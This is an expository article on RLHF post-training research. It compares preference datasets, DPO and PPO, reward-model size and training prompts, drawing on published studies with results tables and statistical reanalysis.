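OpenAI disclosed the number of labellers, the size of the datasets and the size of the reward model for InstructGPT. A year later, in its report on GPT-4 (2023), it withheld the training method and how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Since then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally published test results and safety assessments for their leading models, with at most a general description of post-training, so an outsider cannot complete a row of the first table for these models. The missing entries include who judges the answers, how often the developer collects new comparisons, how the reward models work and what share of training each kind of reward receives. Open developers can be vague as well. Chang and colleagues complain that accounts of post-training often leave out the details another team would need most.

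Open recipes can partly replace closed ones. Amazon's Rufus-Air, which relies on public data and borrowed components, starts from the same base model as Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. In Amazon's own tests, it beats Z.ai's finished version on every reported benchmark except creative writing. Amazon had the advantage of working later, with public datasets that already contained answers from strong models.

This reliance on other models' outputs limits the comparison. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 supplied judgements for Ai2's recipes, and much of Amazon's SFT data came from models such as DeepSeek-R1. Readers can learn little from these recipes about how to build preference data from scratch with human labellers, or about what happens when a developer updates its reward model over many rounds. Meta's description of Llama 3 is the best public guide to both, but it dates from 2024, and Llama 3 did not use online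 reinforcement learning.

Open recipes are more useful for understanding mechanisms than for estimating the size of their effects. Whoever runs the training, a reward model will lose accuracy on unfamiliar answers, and GRPO will enlarge small differences in a noisy score. It is harder to predict how many points a closed developer would gain from a better reward model or a new set of prompts, because its settings for all the other components may be different.

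## The 2024 study that varied all four components

Published recipes differ in too many ways for anyone to tell what a single component contributed. Ivison and colleagues started from one model, changed each of the four components in turn, and scored the resulting policies on the same tests. They published the study in June 2024 and revised it that October, adding a significance test and some runs on a second base model. The figures for the main experiments did not change.

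### The starting model and the tests

The starting model was Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model that Ai2 had built on Meta's Llama 2. It was a strong open model for its time, but it solved only 46% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Ai2 had not yet added checkable rewards to its recipe, so the reward model was the only source of reward. The results apply to models of that generation, and the effects may differ in size for later ones.

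Ivison and colleagues used 11 benchmarks in six categories. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, tests factual knowledge. TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, tests truthfulness. GSM8K and Big Bench Hard test reasoning, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test coding, and ToxiGen and XSTest test safety. IFEval and two versions of AlpacaEval test instruction following. A program can check the answers to IFEval, while a language model judges the answers to AlpacaEval.

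The overall score is the average of the six categories, so a benchmark that shares its category counts for less. TruthfulQA is alone in its category and counts for a sixth of the total, while GSM8K shares a category and counts for a twelfth. The same gain in points therefore raises the overall score twice as much on TruthfulQA as on GSM8K, and a component that mainly improves mathematics will look weaker on this average than one that mainly improves truthfulness.

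### Fourteen preference datasets

To compare preference data, Ivison and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. In the table, "synthetic" means the preferences came from language models, and "web" means they came from votes on forum posts.

| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
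| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, rated by aspect | Synthetic | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | Synthetic | 60,908 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
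| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.9 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 54.7 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 judgements | Synthetic | 19,465 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human judgements | Human | 9,686 | 56.1 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
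| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

Overall scores range from 51.5 to 61.0, but most datasets changed the model's score little. The median is 57.2, only 0.4 points above the SFT model, and three datasets made the model worse. The Chatbot Arena datasets, which sharply lowered safety, have the two lowest scores. Without the safety category, the range across datasets shrinks from 9.5 points to about 5.5.

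The gains were also concentrated in a few abilities. The better version of UltraFeedback raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6, which together account for about 3.5 points of its 4.2-point overall gain. Factual knowledge scores differed by at most a point across all the datasets. Ivison and colleagues conclude that the public preference data of the time was useful for improving chat abilities and style, but much less useful for teaching facts.

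They also conclude that synthetic data generally beat human and web data. That conclusion rests largely on UltraFeedback and Nectar, because the other three synthetic datasets scored below both HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. The datasets differ in prompts, answers and size as well as who judged them, so the ranking cannot show that a model is a better judge than a person.

The two versions of UltraFeedback allow a closer comparison because they share their prompts and their pool of answers. The version that picks the better answer by averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness scored 0.7 points higher than the version that uses a single overall rating. HelpSteer also averages separate ratings, and it nearly matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many pairs. Separate ratings may therefore be worth the extra effort, although each of these scores comes from a single reported run.

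Another experiment split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers. Ivison and colleagues took 10,000 prompts with answers from strong models such as GPT-4, 10,000 with answers from middling models and 10,000 with answers from weak models. Training on these subsets gave scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. They infer that the judgements matter more than the quality of the answers. GPT-4 judged the answers in all three subsets, so the experiment is good evidence that the strength of the models writing the answers mattered little in this dataset, but it did not directly test how much the scores would have improved with better judgements.

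The researchers also split the dataset by the source of its prompts. Five of the six subsets scored highest in at least one category of ability, which supports using a varied set of prompts. No subset reached the full dataset's score of 61.0, but every subset was also much smaller.

Dataset size had some effect of its own. In a later experiment, Ivison and colleagues cut their three largest datasets to 60,908 pairs each. The overall DPO score fell from 57.8 to 56.7 for StackExchange, from 59.2 to 58.4 for Nectar and from 58.1 to 57.8 for HH-RLHF. Truthfulness for StackExchange fell by 11 points.

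### PPO against DPO

Ivison and colleagues used the cut-down datasets to compare algorithms. For each of five datasets, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, using the same labels for both. The last column of the table shows the gap between the two algorithms when the safety category is excluded.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Gain from PPO | Gain without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
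| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | −0.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| UltraFeedback, rated by aspect | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Average | | | +0.7 | +0.4 |

PPO scored higher on all five datasets, and the October revision reports the average gain as statistically significant (p < 0.05 in a paired t-test). Running this test on the five overall gains gives a p-value of about 0.04. Random variation between training runs would make those five gains vary, so the test partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. It supports a small average advantage for PPO on these tests, but it cannot establish the gain on any one dataset.

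PPO's advantage over DPO varied by ability. In coding, PPO scored 2.9 points higher on average and did better on every dataset. Its 1.3-point average gain in reasoning came mostly from Nectar, and its 2.3-point gain in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena. In truthfulness, PPO scored 2.5 points lower on average, beating DPO only on UltraFeedback. A developer who cared most about truthfulness and had only Nectar could reasonably have preferred DPO, which scored 68.1 on that dataset, compared with 60.1 for PPO.

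Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step without being shown examples, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning. They did not isolate the cause, because switching to PPO introduced newly sampled answers and a separate reward model at the same time. Lambert (2024), a co-author of the study, said in a talk about it, *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*, that "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

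On UltraFeedback, PPO took about three days on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, after some ten hours of training for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Sampling answers used more than 95% of PPO's training time, so Ivison and colleagues tried sampling answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. This cut a run from 60 hours to 12, but some updates then used answers from a slightly older version of the policy, and the overall score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Using 256 prompts with four answers to each took 32 hours and scored 61.4. They concluded that PPO works best when every update uses answers from the current policy.

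The set-up that scored 61.7 in that experiment scored 62.2 in the comparison with DPO. The paper does not explain the difference, but the simplest reading is that the scores come from two runs of the same recipe. If so, chance alone can move the overall score by about half a point, which is nearly as much as it fell with larger batches.

### Better reward models, similar policies

Ivison and colleagues tried to improve the reward model by increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters and by replacing its UltraFeedback training data with a mixture of six datasets, which included UltraFeedback and had about 260,000 pairs in total. They trained one reward model for each combination of size and training data, making four. The policy always had 13 billion parameters and trained on UltraFeedback prompts.

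The researchers tested the reward models directly, with RewardBench and a best-of-16 test, before using them for PPO. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. In the best-of-16 test, the SFT model writes 16 answers to each question, the reward model picks one, and only that answer is graded. The best-of-16 average covers only the benchmarks that need a written answer, so it cannot be compared with the overall score after PPO.

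| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K, best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

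All three reward models built to improve on the original beat it on both direct tests, but only one produced a better policy overall. The 13B model trained on the mixture scored highest on RewardBench, but the policy trained with it using PPO came last. The 70B model trained on UltraFeedback raised the overall score by 0.6 points, about 0.4 of which came from a 5-point gain on GSM8K. The 70B model trained on the mixture gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but a lower overall score than the original.

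The GSM8K columns show how much a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness in training can differ. Using the 70B reward model trained on the mixture to choose among the SFT model's answers gave 67.5% correct, but training the policy against it gave only 51.5%. One possible explanation is that the best-of-16 test uses the reward model on the mathematics problems themselves, while PPO uses it to score answers to UltraFeedback's general prompts, so whatever the policy learns has to carry over to mathematics. Another is that the policy's answers change during PPO and may become harder to score accurately. Ivison and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other, but their experiments with mathematics prompts somewhat support the first.

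The best KL penalty also depended on the reward model. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 caused a large drop in the overall score, while the 70B model did better with a lower $\beta$. This fits the idea that a stronger reward model is harder to exploit, so the policy needs less restraint. Ivison and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 with the smaller reward models and 0.0325 with the larger ones, so their comparisons of reward model size also include a change in the penalty.

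The setting that looks best also depends on the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose as $\beta$ fell, even while GSM8K scores declined. GPT-4 was the judge for both AlpacaEval 2 and UltraFeedback, so a policy that fits the reward model more closely also fits the preferences behind AlpacaEval 2 scores. Longer training had a similar effect. Over three passes through the prompts, IFEval scores peaked halfway through the first pass and GSM8K scores peaked at the end of it, but AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising and so did not show the overoptimization.

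### Training prompts that match the test

Ivison and colleagues also tested whether training on prompts more similar to a test's would raise the score on that test. They ran PPO with each of the four reward models on sets of about 20,000 prompts. One set came from the GSM8K training problems. Another contained math prompts from general collections of user requests, which they had sorted by topic using Tülu 2 70B. For comparison, they used a random sample of UltraFeedback. All rewards during training came from the reward model, even though the GSM8K problems have known answers.

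The benefit of mathematics prompts depended on the reward model. The GSM8K problems worked well with both 70B reward models, and the best resulting policy reached 62% on the GSM8K test, up from 46% for the SFT model. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, both sets of mathematics prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts. The mathematics prompts from user requests also worked poorly with the 13B model trained on the mixture and the 70B model trained on UltraFeedback. A plausible reason is that these prompts were too unlike the reward models' training data.

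The prompts account for only part of the 16-point gain. With the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, 60,908 general prompts had already brought the policy to 58%. The matching prompts improved on the best result from general prompts by at most about 4 points, though there were only a third as many of them.

Ivison and colleagues next tested whether a better balance of topics would help the policy overall. They pooled UltraFeedback's prompts with 20,000 on mathematics and 20,000 on coding, and drew 60,908 at random, the same number as before. The overall score fell with every reward model. The researchers suggest that UltraFeedback already covered mathematics and coding well enough, and that the new mix left fewer prompts for other tasks.

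### Eight runs as a factorial experiment

Four reward models, each paired with two sets of prompts, make eight runs. These runs form a complete factorial study of the reward model's size, the reward model's training data and the policy's training prompts. All eight use PPO.

| Reward model size | Reward model data | Training prompts | GSM8K | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
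| 13B | UltraFeedback | Mixed | 54.5 | 47.8 | 61.9 |
| 13B | Mixture | UltraFeedback | 51.0 | 46.8 | 61.6 |
| 13B | Mixture | Mixed | 50.5 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
| 70B | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 47.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B | UltraFeedback | Mixed | 56.5 | 48.4 | 62.4 |
| 70B | Mixture | UltraFeedback | 51.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 |
| 70B | Mixture | Mixed | 52.0 | 44.9 | 61.1 |

Ivison and colleagues did not calculate main effects or interactions, so we calculated the ones here from their scores. The four runs with a 70B reward model average 62.03 overall and the four with a 13B reward model average 61.65, so the larger size adds about 0.4 points.

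| Change | GSM8K | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from 13B to 70B | +2.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Reward model data from UltraFeedback to the mixture | −4.3 | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| Training prompts from UltraFeedback to mixed | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

Switching the reward model's data to the mixture has the largest effect in every column, and it makes the policy worse, even though the mixture contains UltraFeedback and about 200,000 further pairs. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy StackExchange pairs hurt the 70B reward model on coding, since training on the mixture lowered its score on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which are mostly about code.

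Some of these averages hide interactions. On GSM8K, the larger reward model adds 3.5 points when both sizes train on UltraFeedback, but only 1.0 when both train on the mixture. On coding, the mixed prompts, which include extra coding prompts, raise the score by 0.6 points with reward models trained on UltraFeedback but lower it by 2.1 with reward models trained on the noisier mixture. One would expect this if a reward model's errors matter most on the prompts that the policy trains on most.

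Changing one component at a time would have given a misleading prediction. Compared with the first row of the table of runs, the larger reward model alone raises the GSM8K score by 5.0 points, the mixture alone lowers it by 2.0, and the mixed prompts alone raise it by 1.5. If these effects simply added up, all three changes together would score 57.5, but the measured score in the last row is 52.0.

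The GSM8K scores are less precise than they look. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced the set of tests that Ivison and colleagues extended, used a random 200 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions to save time. Ivison and colleagues do not mention a sample, but all their reported GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, as they would be with 200 questions. If the sample was 200 questions, each half-point is one question, and a score near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Comparing policies on the same questions cancels some of this error, but an interaction of 2.5 points is still only five questions. The 16-point gain from 46% to 62% is 32 questions and is much harder to attribute to chance.

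For the overall score, the half-point gap between the two results for one set-up gives a rough estimate of the noise. If gaps of that size are typical, each main effect has a standard error of about a quarter of a point. The drop in score from the mixture is then much larger than chance would likely produce, while the effects of size and prompts are less certain. All four comparisons for each factor go in the same direction, but the eight runs share only four reward models, so one badly trained reward model would have distorted two runs.

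### The order of importance

Ivison and colleagues rank the quality of the preference data as the most important component, followed by the algorithm, the quality of the reward model, and finally targeted training prompts. The first version of their paper called this a clear ordering, but the October revision dropped the word "clear".

The study tested 14 preference datasets but only two algorithms, and the best and worst of 14 datasets will usually be further apart than any two settings of another component. A fairer measure is the average gap between two datasets picked at random, which is 2.5 points under DPO. Among the five datasets used to compare algorithms, the average gap is 2.9 points under DPO and 2.8 under PPO. Switching between PPO and DPO changed the score by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm for this model and these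 tests, even after allowing for the number of settings. Co-author Nathan Lambert similarly concluded in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that variants of an algorithm normally differ less than popular datasets do.

It is harder to conclude that the *quality* of the data mattered most, because switching datasets changes the prompts, the answers, the judgements and often the number of pairs. With PPO, it also changes the reward model and the prompts used to train the policy. The two versions of UltraFeedback differ only in how ratings are turned into preferences, and the gain from using the better version was 0.7 points, no larger than the average gain from PPO.

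The evidence for ranking the algorithm above the reward model is weaker. With UltraFeedback, switching to PPO added 1.2 points overall and then enlarging the reward model added 0.6, but the difference between these gains is close to the apparent noise. On mathematics, the larger reward model helped more, adding 5 points, while PPO beat DPO by at most 2.5. The ranking also counts only improvements. Training the reward model on the mixture lowered scores by 1.0 point on average, more than changing the algorithm raised them. That drop can be counted as an effect of the reward model or of the preference data, depending on how the two are defined.

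The runs on a second base model raise the most doubt about ranking training prompts last. Ivison and colleagues repeated the SFT stage on Llama 3 8B and then compared several forms of preference training, with the same settings as before.

| Training on Llama 3 8B | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.6 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 56.2 | 55.6 | 71.4 | 64.1 |
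| PPO, 8B reward model | 57.0 | 55.9 | 69.6 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 60.8 | 55.0 | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 40.6 | 48.2 | 62.4 | 58.9 |

PPO and the larger reward model again helped by a little under a point each. The paper's text says that DPO beat PPO on Llama 3, but the published scores show the opposite. Lambert's newsletter also reported less success with PPO on other base models than on Llama 2, but gave no figures.

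The mixed prompts lowered the score by 0.4 points on Llama 2 with the same size of reward model, and by 6.9 points on Llama 3. This was the largest effect of any component in the Llama 3 runs, and it left the model below its SFT starting point. Reasoning fell by 20 points, although a third or more of the prompts had been chosen to help with mathematics and coding. Ivison and colleagues say only that the mixed prompts did not improve performance. The run may have become unstable, since they had chosen their PPO settings in trials on Llama 2, and some of those trials had collapsed when PPO trained for too long. Repeating the run with a different random seed or a higher KL penalty would have helped to tell a failed run from a real effect of the prompts.

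The low rank for prompts therefore fairly reflects how much the prompts tested could improve the overall score, but it is not a reliable guide to how much a bad choice of prompts can lower it. The PPO runs on Llama 3 all used reward models trained on UltraFeedback, so they can't show whether the choice of preference data would again have mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

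## The case that preference data matters most

People who put preference data first claim that switching datasets changes a model more than switching algorithms does, as Ivison and colleagues found on Llama 2. They also argue that every later step relies on the labels for information about what people want, so no later step can recover a distinction that the labels lack.

Suppose that in every labelled pair of answers about the presentation, the warmer answer is also the longer one. The labels would then be equally consistent with a labeller who likes warmth and one who likes length. A new comparison between a short, warm answer and a long, brisk one would settle which is right, whereas a larger reward model or a switch from DPO to PPO wouldn't.

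Random labelling mistakes do less harm. If labellers prefer one answer with probability $p$, and chance then flips a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels, the recorded preference is

$$\tilde p = \tfrac12 + (1-2\epsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

If labellers prefer the better answer with probability $p = 0.9$ and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the recorded preference falls to 0.7. The reward gap that a Bradley-Terry model infers shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.85, but the better answer still gets the higher reward. The preference's margin over 0.5 halves from 0.4 to 0.2, so detecting it takes roughly four times as many labels. More labels would not help if the labellers consistently favoured long answers, because the new labels would have the same bias. The argument about information is therefore strong for missing comparisons and consistent biases, and weaker for random noise.

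### Five datasets on eight models

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested public datasets on newer models than Llama 2. It ran DPO with the same training settings on five datasets and eight SFT models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and scored the results on 14 benchmarks. The table gives average scores for two of the models. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, give the gain over the SFT model across all eight models.

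| Dataset | Approximate size | Source of the judgements | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average gain | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 50.1 | 56.6 | – | – |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | GPT-4o | 54.0 | 59.6 | +3.1 | +1.3 to +4.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | GPT-4 | 51.4 | 58.4 | +1.9 | +1.1 to +3.3 |
| ORPO mix | 44,000 | Several public datasets | 52.1 | 58.5 | +1.2 | −0.9 to +2.4 |
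| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | People | 50.4 | 57.0 | +0.5 | −0.4 to +1.7 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | Bugs inserted on purpose | 50.2 | 58.1 | +0.4 | −1.4 to +2.0 |

TuluDPO, which Ai2 built for Tülu 3, came first on all eight models. UltraFeedback came second on five models and the ORPO mix (named after an algorithm, though these runs all used DPO) on the other three. On SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the ORPO mix came last and made the model worse, while UltraFeedback added 2.9 points.

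The same dataset can affect two models differently. Code-Preference-Pairs raised both Llama's and Qwen's scores on HumanEval, a programming test, by about 12 points. It also lowered Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 10 points, but barely changed Qwen's.

Two of the five datasets picked at random differ on average by 1.9 points on Llama and 1.1 on Qwen, compared with 2.5 points for the 14 datasets in the 2024 study. The Llama and Qwen gaps are still larger than the 0.7 points between PPO and DPO in the 2024 study, but the two studies used different models and tests. Djuhera and colleagues used only DPO, so their own results can't show whether data matters more than the algorithm.

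These comparisons also can't separate a dataset's quality from its size. TuluDPO is about 25 times as large as HelpSteer2, covers more kinds of task and already contains much of UltraFeedback. With the same training settings, a larger dataset probably also gave the model more updates.

### Labels that a second judge rejects

Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels by scoring both answers in every pair with FsfairX, a public reward model. In four of the datasets, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected program contains a deliberate mistake. For HelpSteer2, the score differences clustered around zero, which suggests that the two answers in many of its pairs are about equally good.

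This does not show that 20–30% of the labels are wrong. FsfairX makes errors of its own, and it is not a fully independent check because its training data included UltraFeedback. Apple's human graders also disagreed with one another on 20–30% of a sample of Apple's preference data, so a similar rate of disagreement between a reward model and the labels may simply reflect slightly different standards.

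Removing the disputed pairs is a better test, because an improvement in the model would suggest that their labels were harmful. Djuhera and colleagues tried this on HelpSteer3, a newer set of human judgements. Keeping only the pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label raised the average score by 0.7 points on Llama and 0.4 on Qwen, despite the smaller dataset. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest score gaps lowered the average by 1.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen, though some of that loss may come from discarding so much data.

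### How UltraMix was filtered

Djuhera and colleagues then built a better mixture from the five datasets. They kept a pair only if a language model rated its prompt good or excellent and harder than very easy, and the reward model preferred the chosen answer. They next removed the pairs whose chosen answers scored lowest, a quarter of the pairs in most datasets and four-fifths in the code dataset, which would otherwise have taken up too much of the mixture. After they removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs remained.

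This first version beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen, and did worse on code and instruction following. Strict filtering had removed many ordinary requests for information. The researchers added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with less polished prompts. The final mixture, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. It beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

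Most of the gain on Llama came from the 20,000 pairs added at the end, so the balance of tasks seems to have mattered at least as much as clean labels. The last 3,000 pairs alone raised the average on every model. However, the researchers chose what to add after seeing which benchmark scores were low, and reported scores on the same benchmarks. New tests would show how much of the improvement carries over.

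One of their comparisons is hard to trust. They report that UltraMix beats a filter that keeps only pairs with wide score gaps, but on Qwen that filter's scores are within 0.03 points of TuluDPO's on all 14 benchmarks. Two separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

### A good answer or a wide gap

UltraMix's filters favour pairs with a correct label and a good chosen answer. Researchers disagree about how much the quality of the chosen answer matters. A pair might help because its chosen answer is worth imitating, or because the difference between its two answers indicates how the policy should change.

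In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the chosen answer matters most. They scored several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model from the Skywork series and built datasets that differed in the quality of the chosen answers and in the gap between chosen and rejected answers. They then trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on each dataset with DPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length and averaged over three runs.

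| | Lower-quality chosen answers | Higher-quality chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 21.3 | 28.4 |
| Large gap | 24.3 | 33.0 |

Improving the chosen answers added 7.1 points when the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers was small and 8.7 when it was large. Widening the gap added 3.0 points with the worse chosen answers and 4.6 with the better ones, but these figures overstate its effect because the wide-gap datasets also had slightly better chosen answers. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers identical and changed only the rejected ones, a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

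They also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel. The ideal policy then reproduces the chosen answers, which is why Pan and colleagues expect the quality of those answers to set a limit. But developers commonly use a $\beta$ of 0.1 or less. At 0.1, the ratio of an answer's frequency among the chosen answers to its frequency among the rejected ones is raised to the tenth power, so a ratio of 2 multiplies the answer's weight by 1,024. The policy can therefore move well past the chosen answers, in whatever direction separates them from the rejected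 ones.

### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this kind of extrapolation. It proposes that a model can improve by learning the difference (the delta) between two answers, even when neither is better than what the model already writes.

In the simplest experiment, a small Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81. SFT on the same three-heading answers instead lowered the original average to 4.4. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The increase therefore clearly came from the direction of the preference. The experiment also shows a danger of this training, since the model learned to turn nearly every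 word into a heading.

They then applied the idea to general ability. Starting from Tülu 3's SFT model and preference prompts, they took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge to rate the answers. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Ai2's original preference data, which used answers from much larger models and ratings from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

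To find out what made these pairs work, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average quality gap up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered until it roughly matched that of the model being trained, and made little difference beyond that. The two datasets that lowered the score each paired the largest Qwen model with another strong one, and training on them made both chosen and rejected answers less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

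### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies started from the same SFT model, so their different conclusions cannot be due to the starting model. They are also unlikely to be due to the benchmark, because the weak Qwen pairs beat Ai2's data on AlpacaEval 2 as well.

The quality of the chosen answers is a better candidate. Pan and colleagues took many answers from UltraFeedback, which contains answers from models of 2023 and earlier. The lower-quality chosen answers may well have been worse than what Tülu 3's SFT model could already write. Geng and colleagues also found that better chosen answers help when the answers are below the model's own level. Nobody has scored the two sets of answers on the same scale to check.

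The high-quality answers in Pan and colleagues' experiments were good enough to imitate. SFT on the best answers alone reached 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO on the same answers paired with the worst reached 36.5. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the one in training, so the weak pairs must have helped mainly through the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. The studies therefore indicate that the chosen answer must be reliably better than the rejected one and not far below the policy's own level, but they differ on how much is gained when it is above that level.

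Two further results suggest that neither the quality of the answers nor the gap between them is sufficient. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) isolated quality by training on pairs with tied scores, some with two good answers and some with two bad ones. Training on the good pairs worked slightly better than training on the bad pairs for Mistral, but slightly worse for Llama 3. A gap can also be too wide for the model to learn much from the pair. DPO's weight on a pair falls below 0.01 at a margin of 5, so pairs with better rejected answers keep contributing for longer, as *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out.

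Developers can avoid choosing between the two accounts by selecting data that satisfies both. For most of its DPO data, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Japanese model, used only prompts whose best answer scored above 6 out of 10 and whose worst scored at least 2 points lower. It also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

OLMo 3 also combines the two. The preference data for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model pairs chosen answers from Qwen3 32B with rejected answers from a model about one-fiftieth of the size. According to *Olmo 3*, DPO raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 75.1, and on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7. Instruction following fell by 2 points. Qwen3 32B is much stronger than the model Ai2 was training, so these gains support using a wide gap but do not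 show whether weak chosen answers would have been enough.

### When the label reveals the author

Taking every chosen answer from one model and every rejected answer from another creates the kind of consistent bias that more data cannot fix. The policy can learn to recognise the preferred author's habits instead of better answers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how far one habit gives the label away. If the two models show it in fractions $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their answers, someone who looks only for that habit can guess the label with accuracy

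$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the stronger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 70% of the time. Ten times as many pairs from the same two models would not change that figure. With many models, one that often uses bullet points writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others, so bullet points predict the label less accurately.

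Curci and colleagues found such clues in real data. In pairs from two Qwen3 models, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting perfectly separated the chosen and rejected answers of one pair of models. When they trained OLMo 2 1B on several datasets that each used answers from a single pair of models, its average score fell by 0.1 points. The original dataset, which had answers from many models and used a language model as judge, raised the score by 4.8 points. The policies learned to tell chosen from rejected answers much more accurately on the single-pair data, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match.

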